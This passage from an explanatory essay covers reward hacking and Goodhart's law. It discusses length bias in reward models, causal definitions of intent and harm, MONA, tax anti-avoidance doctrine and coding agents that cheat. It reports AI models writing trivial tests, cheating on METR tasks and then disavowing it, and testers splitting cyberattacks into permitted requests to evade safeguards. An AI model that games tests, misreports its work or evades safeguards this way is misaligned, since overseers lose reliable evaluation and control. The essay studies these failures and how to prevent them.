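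ODIN reduced the preference for longer answers but did not eliminate it. Its accuracy was 82.4 per cent when people had preferred the longer response and 45.4 per cent when they had preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that it scored the longer response higher in about 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 66 per cent for people. One possible reason is that the training terms measured correlation with length separately among preferred responses and among rejected ones. A reward model can show no correlation within either group and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

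*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a stricter standard, counterfactual invariance, which requires that a response's reward stay the same when only its length changes. Testing this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in length, but it is very hard to cut a 100-word response to 50 words without changing what it says. The method therefore requires only that the reward be statistically independent of length, which is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

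For example, suppose a reward model gives 1 point to long answers on mathematics and short answers on everything else, and 0 to all other answers. If the four combinations of topic and length are equally common, half of the long answers and half of the short answers earn a point, so reward is statistically independent of length, even though switching any answer from long to short or short to long changes its reward.

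Requiring scores to be independent of length can also be too strict. The requirement follows from a causal diagram that treats length as a spurious factor, but in the diagram at the start of this section, informativeness causes length. Even a perfect measure of informativeness would therefore give longer answers higher scores on average, and forcing independence would discard some of the scores' information about how informative the answers are. Accuracy on human labels is a poor check for this loss because the labels contain the length bias too.

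A more recent method, CausalRM, separates the features that should determine the reward from those that should not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that CausalRM's rewards were substantially less sensitive than those of strong alternatives to length in mathematical answers and to sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of truth) in open-ended conversation. The sycophancy result is more clearly an improvement. Li and colleagues' example of a useful long answer applies to mathematical reasoning, so lower sensitivity to length there could mean less padding or less credit for showing the work.

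### Features that nobody has listed

These corrections require someone to name the unwanted feature first. The Arena's original list omitted emoji and tone, which its operators added after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Dubois and colleagues point out that model judges also favour lists and their own outputs, and that a regression could include a term for each. But a developer who optimises the corrected score can still raise it through any favoured feature that lacks a term, without knowing which feature it is.

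The remaining bias may be large. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* corrected for length but left the other problems with model judges unsolved, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same irrelevant answer to every AlpacaEval instruction and obtained a raw win rate of 76.9 per cent and a length-controlled one of 86.5 per cent.

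## Defining intent and harm in a causal model: a proposal for the objective

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the objective more generally than the corrections for length and style do. If a designer could define what it means for a system to raise its score through the wrong causal path, or to make someone worse off, a secondary term could penalise either directly.

A hypothetical video service recommends one clip to a user today and another tomorrow. The goal G is to serve the user's interests, and the proxy M is the number of clicks. The user likes documentaries and clicks on one with probability 0.6. An outrage clip has only a 0.4 chance of a click today, but it changes the user's tastes so that another outrage clip tomorrow has a 0.9 chance. Tomorrow the service will show whatever the user then prefers.

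```
recommendation ───> clicks today ──────────────────> total clicks
       │                                                  ^
       └──> tastes tomorrow ───> clicks tomorrow ─────────┘
```

Starting with a documentary gives 1.2 expected clicks, and starting with an outrage clip gives 1.3, so a system that maximises M starts with the outrage clip. Clicks are a fair sign of what interests people when the service doesn't change their tastes. This is a case of causal Goodhart because the system gets more clicks by changing those tastes.

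In a causal graph like this one, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. A structural causal model adds a formula that computes each variable from its direct causes and a chance factor. An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes, as when the service assigns clips at random. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person, with the same chance factors, if the action had been different.

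### What an action is for

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses such models to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition. In the refined version, an agent intends an outcome if an alternative action would be at least as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome, and if guaranteeing a smaller set of outcomes would not be enough. The definition refers only to what the choice depends on, so it can apply to software without any claim about a mind.

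In the video example, suppose the user's tastes would change in the same way whatever the service showed today. Starting with a documentary would then give 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 clicks, more than the 1.3 from starting with the outrage clip, so there would be no reason to show the clip. By this definition, the system intends to change the user's tastes.

Now suppose outrage clips also cost the user sleep, and that lost sleep has no effect on clicks. Guaranteeing the lost sleep would leave the documentary at 1.2, so the system does not intend it. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it. Some accounts of intent, including legal ones, also count side effects that a person knew were almost certain. A term based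 on the narrower definition would not penalize Bob for destroying the car.

The refinement also corrects an error in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about a particular outcome, which requires that outcome to be the best one available. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its best possible score. Their definition implies that the system intends people to watch only when they are asleep, which it can't influence. Under the newer definition, the system intends the viewing that it causes.

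Both definitions depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. The person intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if one variable covers both. Similarly, a model of the video service with no variable for tastes can't represent an intention to change them.

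An intent term is supposed to score how faithfully the system does what the designer meant, whereas these definitions concern what the system's action is for. To connect the two, the designer has to specify which ways of getting a high score are acceptable. The term can then penalise a policy that intends to use any other way.

### Cutting the route through tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the system's incentive to influence certain parts of the world instead of penalising its intention to do so. They call a part "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence over it can easily do harm. People's tastes and political beliefs are examples. A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designer holds the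 delicate part at the value it would have had after some default action.

If the default is to show a documentary, the user's tastes stay as they are and tomorrow's expected clicks are always 0.6:

| First clip | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Outrage clip | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| More popular outrage clip | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

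The path-specific objective favours the documentary over the other of the first two clips. It gives the system no incentive to change the user's tastes, although the system can still adapt if they change for another reason, such as a friend's enthusiasm for chess. A penalty on every change in what the user watches would also prevent this adaptation.

The third clip shows why removing an incentive does not prevent the effect. The system chooses it under both objectives because it gets more clicks today, so the user's tastes change just as much in either case. Under the ordinary objective, the system intends both the clicks and the change in tastes, since guaranteeing only one of them would not make the documentary as good a choice as the clip. Under the path-specific objective, the system intends only today's clicks, and the change in tastes is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

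Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that actions not aimed at the delicate part be unlikely to damage it. Their experiment did not meet this condition. They simulated a service with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. They treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, and accurate recommendations made them drift faster by showing people the same topics more often.

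To use the method, a designer must draw the graph, choose a default, at least partly observe people's tastes and make a moral judgement about what counts as delicate. The designer must also estimate how those tastes would have developed under the default. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Even a poor estimate removes the system's incentive to change people's tastes, provided that the estimate doesn't depend on the action under evaluation. A poor estimate may still make the recommendations worse.

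### Harm as a comparison with the default

A measure of harm can include side effects, because it doesn't depend on what the action was for. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare a person's utility U after an action with what the same person's utility would have been after a default action. If U₀ is the utility under the default, the expected harm is

h = average of max(0, U₀ − U).

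The maximum stops gains for some people from cancelling losses for others. The objective then becomes V = U − λh, which has the same form as C = M + λS.

Their example compares two medical treatments with the same recovery rate, but the same numbers can describe two video feeds. Suppose the default is a plain chronological feed, which would satisfy 50 of every 100 users. Feed A satisfies 30 of the other 50 and doesn't change the outcome for anyone else. Feed B satisfies each user with probability 0.8, whether or not the default would have satisfied them. Both feeds satisfy 80 users, but feed B leaves about 10 people dissatisfied who would have been satisfied with the default. If satisfaction counts as 1, the expected harm is 0 for feed A and 0.1 for feed B. With λ at 1, V is 0.8 for feed A and 0.7 for feed B.

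Deducting extra points whenever someone is dissatisfied with feed B gives the same result only until the audience changes. If feed B becomes harmless and feed A starts to cause the harm feed B used to cause, while both still satisfy 80 users, the deduction favours the harmful feed.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective factual if it scores only the situation, the action and the outcome that actually followed. Under mild conditions on the user's utility, they show that for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the objective favour needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would have done less harm without lowering expected utility. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is. Retraining in the new conditions doesn't help, because the objective itself favours the harm. With any positive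 λ, the harm-penalised objective never favours needless harm.

Penalising harm also differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has put $80 into an investment that returns $100 on average, but the amount is uncertain. An assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the weight of the penalty, and it cancels the investment if the weight is high enough. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough makes the trade, because it doesn't count losses that Alice would have suffered anyway.

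The researchers also applied the measure to a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that gave the largest average improvement, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the average improvement by only 2 per cent. They describe the extreme harm at the higher dose as an example of Goodhart's law. But researchers cannot observe the same patient on two doses at once, so the harm figures depend on the model's estimate of how each patient would have responded to the other dose.

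### Several graphs for the same data

Suppose the service finds that time spent watching a topic and interest in that topic have a correlation of 0.5. With both measured in standard deviations, two models fit equally well:

- Interest causes watching: watching = 0.5 × interest + noise.
- Watching causes interest: interest = 0.5 × watching + noise.

If both quantities are normally distributed, these models predict the same data, however much the service collects. But if the service makes people watch one standard deviation more of a topic, their interest stays the same under the first model and rises by half a standard deviation under the second. Only the second model includes the route through tastes. The service could find out which model is right by assigning clips at random and measuring interest afterwards.

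*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that anyone who designs incentives for real improvement must solve a causal inference problem. It distinguishes improvement, where people respond to a scoring rule by raising the quality that matters, from gaming, where they raise only the score. For example, if a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, people will contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, and gaming if contributing is only correlated with being a better engineer.

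The proof uses a hypothetical procedure that takes the data and the cost of changing each feature, and returns a scoring rule that produces improvement whenever one exists. To test whether contributions cause skill, we set the cost of changing contributions to zero and make all other costs prohibitively high. If the procedure returns a rule, contributions cause skill. If it finds none, skill causes contributions. Anyone who already knows which variables are directly linked can find the direction of every link by running the procedure once per link. The data alone generally do not determine these directions, so the procedure must include causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect.

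Miller and colleagues stress that these are not hardness results, since designers can do experiments. They also show that rewarding a measure can encourage quality even if the measure doesn't cause it. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding marks produces learning if studying is the easiest way to raise them. The designer therefore has to know how hard each action is for people, as well as the causal graph. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) builds part of this into a learning algorithm, which has to account for both how people change their features and how those changes affect the true outcome.

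### What a perfect trial leaves open

Measuring counterfactual harm requires knowing more than the direction of the arrows in the causal model. Suppose the service randomly assigns users to the default feed or a new one, and finds that 50 per cent are satisfied with the default and 80 per cent with the new feed. Because it never observes the same user under both conditions, the share of people whom the new feed harms could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. Feeds A and B would produce identical results even in a perfect trial, although the definition was meant to distinguish them. Trying both feeds on the same people in turn would help only if the first feed had no lasting effect, which is doubtful when feeds change tastes.

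Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that comparing options in pairs can lead in a circle. They use three hypothetical courses of action for latent tuberculosis:

| Course of action | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 recover, with side effects |
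| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/6 recover, without side effects |

In this example, death ranks as the worst outcome, followed by extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent tuberculosis and the two kinds of recovery. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than without antibiotics, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better without antibiotics than on weak ones. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which always give a consistent order.

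This objection is weaker against Richens and colleagues' objective. With a fixed default, every option gets a single value of V, so the ranking of options can't be circular. Their measure also counts how much worse off people are, whereas Sawant and Stensrud count only how many. Even if the service treated each new feed as the default for judging the next, it would switch only when average utility rose by more than the harm penalty, so it could never return to a feed it had left. A rule that only counts people could allow a series of changes that each help more users than they harm but together leave most users worse off than at the start.

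*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) agrees that counterfactual objectives can express ethical considerations that standard ones cannot, and treats identification as the main difficulty in using them. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses two remedies. The designer can restrict the objective to additive forms, whose averages a trial can identify, or can assume the worst case that fits the data. In the feed example, the worst case is a harm of 0.2, so V is 0.8 − 0.2λ for the new feed and 0.5 for the default. The service should switch if λ is below 1.5. The designer can use this rule to decide whether to leave the default, but still can't use it to choose between feeds A and B.

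### Asking a judge, and shortening the horizon

A designer without a causal model might ask a person or a language model whether each recommendation matched the designer's intent. This adds causal knowledge only if the judge has some. A judge who sees an outrage clip and a high click count can't tell whether the clip served an existing taste or created a new one. If the judge's score is a fixed function of the situation, the action and the outcome, it is also a factual objective, so the theorem on needless harm applies. Richens and colleagues also apply the theorem to rewards learned from human feedback.

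The designer can instead test the system's behaviour, as Ward and colleagues do, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the system still acts the same way. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Its advice changed once help was guaranteed, so by this test GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

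In another case the test gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to harmlessness. The test works only if the observer's causal model matches the system's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly concludes that an observer can only approximately infer a system's beliefs about the harm it causes from its behaviour.

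In the most direct recent test on language models, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025, *MONA*) remove incentives without estimating any counterfactuals. They train an agent on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later, and exclude rewards from later steps. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

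In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was much better. The overseer did not need to detect the trick, because the model no longer got reward from the next step for writing easy tests.

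For the video service, a similar method would count today's clicks and add an editor's forecast of whether the clip will serve the user well. The system would no longer gain from changing users' tastes to get more clicks tomorrow. But if the outrage clip gets more clicks today, only a low forecast from the editor could keep the system from choosing it. MONA likewise doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. MONA can also prevent the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

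The forecast must also not depend on what happens later. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction that also tried learned approval, notes that the guarantees may weaken as this dependence grows, until the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, an editor who learns to approve whatever got the most clicks the next day would restore the original incentive.

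### Supplement or replacement

The harm term depends on U, the user's utility, which belongs to G rather than to the proxy M. If the service uses clicks in place of U, harm means fewer clicks than under the default, and an outrage clip that raises clicks counts as harmless. To avoid this, the designer needs a measure of users' well-being and a model of how recommendations affect it. A designer who had both could optimise well-being directly, so a complete harm term would in effect replace the proxy instead of supplementing it.

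Path-specific objectives and MONA need less knowledge and leave M in place. A designer who knows only that recommendations can change tastes, and that tastes affect later clicks, can stop rewarding the system for clicks gained through that route. The length correction in chatbot rankings uses partial knowledge in a similar way. A designer can block a known route without knowing the rest of the causal graph, which is the best reply to the argument that nobody knows the full graph.

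The reply covers only routes that appear in the graph. Mateusz describes failures in which an action has effects through routes that the learned graph omits. If outrage clips also lead people to unsubscribe from rival channels, and the graph has no variable for subscriptions, the system still gains by showing those clips. Blocking a route also leaves today's clicks an imperfect measure of whether a clip served the user's interests, so the system still chooses the more popular outrage clip.

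## Anti-avoidance rules in tax law: a purpose test against people who respond

Blocking a known route does not block routes the designer has not thought of. Legislators have this problem on a large scale because taxpayers pay professionals to find new routes. Tax codes set measurable conditions, such as who owned a company on the last day of the year, and taxpayers arrange their affairs to meet them. The goal G is for people to pay the tax the legislature intended, and the proxy M is the tax due under the written conditions. Many states have added a secondary term S, a general rule that lets a court or tax authority deny a tax benefit because of the purpose behind a transaction.

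The failure is adversarial Goodhart. As in the cobra story, the reward itself gives people a reason to produce whatever earns it.

### A scheme in numbers

Suppose a woman owns a company that holds $100,000 of shares in another firm. She wants to sell the shares and keep the money. The code taxes dividends at 40 per cent and capital gains at 20 per cent. If her company hands her the shares as a dividend, she owes $40,000.

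Her lawyer notices that the code does not tax stock that people receive in a corporate reorganisation. Her company moves the shares into a new company and gives her all of the new company's stock. A few days later she closes the new company and takes the shares, which the code treats as a capital gain. She can deduct her original cost of $60,000, so she owes 20 per cent of $40,000, or $8,000. After the lawyer's $2,000 fee, she is $30,000 better off.

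In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a scheme with the same steps. The new company did no other business, and nobody had intended it to. The Court accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but decided that this transaction was not "the thing which the statute intended".

Congress could have stopped this scheme by requiring the new company to exist for at least a year, but the next client would still have avoided the tax by keeping the company for 366 days.

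### The economic substance doctrine

American courts built on *Gregory* to develop the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from those effects. The scheme above fails both requirements because the new company did nothing except lower a tax bill.

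Congress also added a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, note that good faith is generally no defence.

Suppose p is the chance that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) discovers the scheme and wins in court. Without a penalty, the woman at worst pays the original $40,000 plus the lawyer's fee, so the scheme is worth trying unless p is above 94 per cent. A 20 per cent penalty lowers that threshold to 78 per cent, and a 40 per cent penalty to 67 per cent. If p were 10 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than eight times the unpaid tax to make the scheme unprofitable. These figures leave out interest, further legal costs and damage to her reputation.

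Codifying the doctrine was controversial. *The Overreaction to Codification* quotes a tax lawyer's explanation that the Bush administration had resisted it for fear of weakening the courts' power to deal with abuse. The worry is reasonable for any purpose test, because a written test gives advisers something definite to satisfy. But a trial court had suggested in 2004 that judges had no authority to override literal compliance with the code, and Congress acted partly to settle that doubt.

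In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine to a much larger scheme in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*. Under a 2017 tax law, an American company owed tax on certain earnings of a foreign subsidiary only if the subsidiary still had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company, generated $4.8 billion of artificial earnings in a Belgian subsidiary, then sold the subsidiary to its own British parent company just before the year ended. The earnings were not taxed, yet they allowed Liberty Global to treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct all of it. The company carried out the sixteenth version of the plan over four days in December 2018, and later sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

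The Treasury had already written a specific regulation to close the gap. A trial judge struck it down because the Treasury had not given the public notice and a chance to comment. The government then relied on the general doctrine and won.

Liberty Global admitted that the first three of its four steps failed both parts of the test, but argued that the doctrine did not apply to transactions that followed the code's literal terms, or to basic business transactions such as setting up a company. The majority rejected both arguments. Under the statute, a "transaction" includes a series of transactions, so the judges assessed the whole plan. They warned that taxpayers would otherwise "inoculate" their schemes by adding ordinary steps. Anthropic's safeguards had no similar provision, which the testers exploited by splitting cyberattacks into permitted requests.

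In dissent, Judge Eid said the majority had given the government "a blank check". Congress had limited the doctrine to transactions where it is relevant, and she thought courts should decide whether it is relevant, as a separate question, before applying the two-part test. She would confine the doctrine to provisions whose wording depends on economic reality or motive, such as a deduction for a "loss". Other provisions invite people to act for tax reasons. Tax credits for clean energy, for example, would achieve little if people who acted to get the credit could not claim it.

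The disagreement continued in August, when the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), with three of twelve judges dissenting. Eid's dissent cites *Patel*, a November 2025 Tax Court decision that did require a separate finding of relevance. The Tax Court still ruled against the taxpayers in *Patel*, who had deducted payments to supposed insurance companies, and upheld the 40 per cent penalty.

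### The British rule and its panel

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule is narrower. Under the *Finance Act 2013*, the rule covers arrangements if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of their main purposes. They are abusive only if they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A judge who considers a scheme unreasonable must therefore still find for the taxpayer if a reasonable person could defend it.

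The judge considers whether the results fit the policy behind the provisions, whether any steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. One warning sign is a taxable profit far below the economic profit, if Parliament did not anticipate this result. In the example, the woman receives $100,000 from her company but pays tax on only $40,000 of it by using a company that lasted a few days. Evidence that the tax authority, HMRC, had already accepted an established practice counts in the taxpayer's favour.

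*Finance Act 2013, Section 211* requires HMRC to prove that the arrangements are abusive and that its correction is just and reasonable. HMRC must also follow a set procedure before a correction takes effect, which can include sending the case to an independent advisory panel. The courts must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it. The double reasonableness test and the burden of proof protect ordinary tax planning, but they also let through more of the doubtful schemes.

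### The principal purpose test in tax treaties

Countries sign treaties to avoid taxing the same income twice, and some treaties are more generous than others. Suppose country A takes 15 per cent of dividends paid to residents of country B but only 5 per cent of dividends paid to residents of country C. A company in B that expects $1 million of dividends from A can set up a company in C to receive them. If the money then passes from C to B without further tax, the company in B saves $100,000. This practice is called treaty shopping, and C is a conduit country.

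In 1977 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, responded with a more specific condition, that the recipient be the beneficial owner of the income. According to *Combatting Abuse by Conduit Companies*, this barely stopped treaty shopping. The OECD's multilateral treaty, in force since July 2018, lets countries amend many existing treaties at once. It includes the principal purpose test, which denies a benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement and granting it would go against the purpose of the treaty provision.

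Mosquera Valderrama (2019), in *What Does the PPT Say about Global Tax Governance?*, reports that countries were mostly choosing the purpose test rather than a detailed list of conditions. Indonesia introduced a purpose test in a 2025 regulation, and the advisory firm MUC Consulting warned readers there that meeting the formal requirements would no longer be enough.

### What the rules did to avoidance

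*The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that general rules reduce tax avoidance. It compares changes in avoidance among firms whose country introduced or strengthened a general rule with changes among firms elsewhere over the same period. Avoidance fell significantly for both domestic and multinational firms. The fall was greatest among firms that had avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.

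An earlier version of their analysis, with a simpler design, estimated that firms' reported tax rates rose by at least two percentage points and corporate tax revenue rose by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of national income. The revenue result mostly lost statistical significance when the sample included only countries that had introduced a rule during the period. Reported tax rates are also only a proxy for avoidance, since they change for other reasons too.

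Governments often pass general anti-avoidance rules together with other reforms, which makes the rules' separate effect hard to measure. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China introduced such a rule in January 2008. But China had rewritten and tightened its tax law at the same time, and the researchers attribute the fall to that wider legislation.

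The results for the principal purpose test are less encouraging. *Multilateral tax treaty revision to combat tax avoidance* (Hohmann, Merlo and Riedel, 2025) found no significant drop in treaty shopping. Hohmann writes in ICTD's *The limited impact of the BEPS Multilateral Instrument* that investment through conduit countries declined moderately at best. Firms also appear to have expanded their real activity in conduit countries, which makes their companies there look less like devices for saving tax. This may explain why conduit countries signed the treaty early, even though it was supposed to end a business they profit from. Incomplete adoption of the treaty may partly explain the disappointing result. Furuseth and Li (2025), drawing on 43 reports in *Improper Use of Tax Treaties and Source Taxation*, also judged the effect of purpose tests on treaty shopping to be unclear.

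General rules may also reduce foreign investment in the countries that adopt them. Cowx and Kerr, in *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, studied three kinds of anti-avoidance rule in OECD and G20 countries, comparing the two years before and after each change. Growth in foreign investment fell by 7.4 to 13.1 percentage points relative to countries without the change. The estimate for general rules rests on only 12 rule changes. Some of the lost investment could have existed only on paper, but Cowx and Kerr reached similar conclusions with a measure designed to exclude such investment.

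### The dispute over purpose tests

Supporters of a purpose test argue that no finite list of rules can anticipate every scheme. A 2010 congressional report, which the Tenth Circuit quotes, makes this point about any tax system based strictly on rules. *Liberty Global* illustrates this, because the company found the gap within months of the law's passage and the specific regulation against it did not survive in court. A purpose test can cover a scheme nobody had imagined when the legislature passed the test.

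Opponents reply that people need to know what they owe before they act. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* acknowledges that detailed rules let taxpayers and the government calculate taxable income with reasonable accuracy. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), in a brief to the Tax Court in the pending case *Harty*, argues that fair notice and the separation of powers require clear limits on the doctrine. In that case, the IRS wants to impose the 40 per cent penalty on a taxpayer who relied on the code's default treatment of instalment sales. The National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* compares the agency's approach to "I know it when I see it".

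Uncertainty is a weak defence for Liberty Global, which conceded that most of its plan had no purpose except to save tax. It's a much better argument for a company choosing between debt and equity, since the tax code allows either and the company may have no reason besides tax to prefer one.

Enforcement can also change while the law stays the same. The tax lawyers Hani and Tebbs write that the IRS first restricted its examiners' use of the codified doctrine and later relaxed those restrictions. Preng and colleagues date the more aggressive approach to 2022. A firm that planned a transaction in 2021 could therefore face a penalty that examiners would have been unlikely to propose at the time.

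Taxpayers also learn what convinces a judge. Preng and colleagues advise them to document a genuine business purpose when they make the transaction. The advice is sensible for an honest firm, but a dishonest one can write a similar memo. The American test offers some protection, because a memo cannot change a taxpayer's economic position.

A firm can, however, satisfy the purpose test by paying for real activity. In the treaty example, the company saves $100,000 a year by routing its dividends through country C. If an office and a part-time accountant there cost $40,000 a year and satisfy the test, the company still gains $60,000. A company with a tenth of the dividends would lose $30,000 and give up the scheme. The test then works like a fixed charge on avoidance, which deters small users but not the largest ones.

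Courts can accept fairly ordinary evidence. Taxsutra, an Indian tax information service, describes a tribunal that allowed treaty benefits to a Luxembourg investment company. It relied on the company's tax residence certificate and its regular spending on lawyers, banks, accountants and advisers. It also noted that over 85 per cent of the company's investments were outside India, which would have been much harder to arrange for show. The company may well have been genuine, but an adviser could easily reproduce the certificate and the bills.

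### Why judging afterwards helps

A judge assesses a scheme after the taxpayer has committed to it, which prevents one of the main ways to exploit a score, comparing the scores of many options and picking the highest. An adviser who could look up official scores for thirty equally bad schemes would pick the most overrated one, as in the optimizer's curse. If the adviser must choose before anyone has scored the schemes, random scoring errors are as likely to hurt the taxpayer as to help.

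This protection covers only errors that the adviser can't predict. If judges reliably give too much credit for an office and local staff, advisers will recommend both. Published rulings make such errors easier to find. The growth of real activity in conduit countries looks like a response to a predictable feature of the test.

A judge can also use facts that the written conditions leave out. In *Liberty Global*, the evidence included planning documents in which the company and its advisers called the loophole a "last day of year rule/mismatch", and sworn testimony from the head of its tax strategy group. None of this affected the tax due under the literal terms of the code. A taxpayer can avoid leaving such evidence, but this is hard when the plan involves professionals in several countries.

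A purpose test also leaves taxpayers without an exact total to maximise. Under the American test, a transaction that lacks a substantial non-tax purpose loses its tax benefit however large that benefit is, whereas in a sum C = M + λS a large enough M can outweigh any fixed penalty from λS. Because "substantial" and "reasonable" are vague, it is risky to design a transaction that only just passes. Opponents object to this uncertainty, but removing all of it would make avoidance easier.

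### What an automated objective could copy

Developers of an automated system could copy several of these features. They can score a series of actions as a whole, so that a harmful plan cannot pass just because each step looks ordinary. They can make a purpose score a condition for earning any reward, or multiply the reward by it, as OpenAI did with its safety score. They can also give the judge evidence that the main score ignores, such as a log of everything the system did, and update the judge when new tricks appear.

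Penalties are easy to add, but if the judge detects only one case of cheating in ten and the penalty equals the reward from cheating, cheating still gains reward on average. Firms can respond to a penalty they have only read about, whereas reinforcement learning changes a policy mostly through the scores of responses that policy has produced. A trick the judge has never caught therefore still receives its full reward.

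The judge could also place the burden of proof on the system, withholding credit unless the system shows that its purpose was legitimate. Cowx and Kerr's results suggest that placing the burden on firms strengthens a rule, but in training it would also reward persuasive explanations, much as tax law rewards well-written memos.

The hardest feature to copy is that a court judges taxpayers after they have committed. A taxpayer may face a court once in a lifetime, while a policy in training can receive a score for each of many thousands of responses, so it can learn to exploit errors in a judge that its developers never disclosed. Replacing the judge regularly would help with errors that differ between judges, but not with errors they all share.

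## Coding agents told or trained not to cheat: an intent judge under pressure

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run programs with little supervision. Developers score them with tests that run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The goal G is code that does what the user asked for, and the proxy M is whether the code passes its tests. An agent can pass without solving the problem, for example by editing the tests.

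Developers have tried to account for intent by telling agents not to cheat, by permitting cheating during training so that it does less harm to the model's other behaviour, and by penalising answers that a judge considers insincere.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models cheated on its programming tasks and disavowed the behaviour when asked. Their behaviour changed little under several sets of instructions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* concludes that the models knew users did not want them to cheat and did it anyway. This is one reason to think a model could learn to confess.

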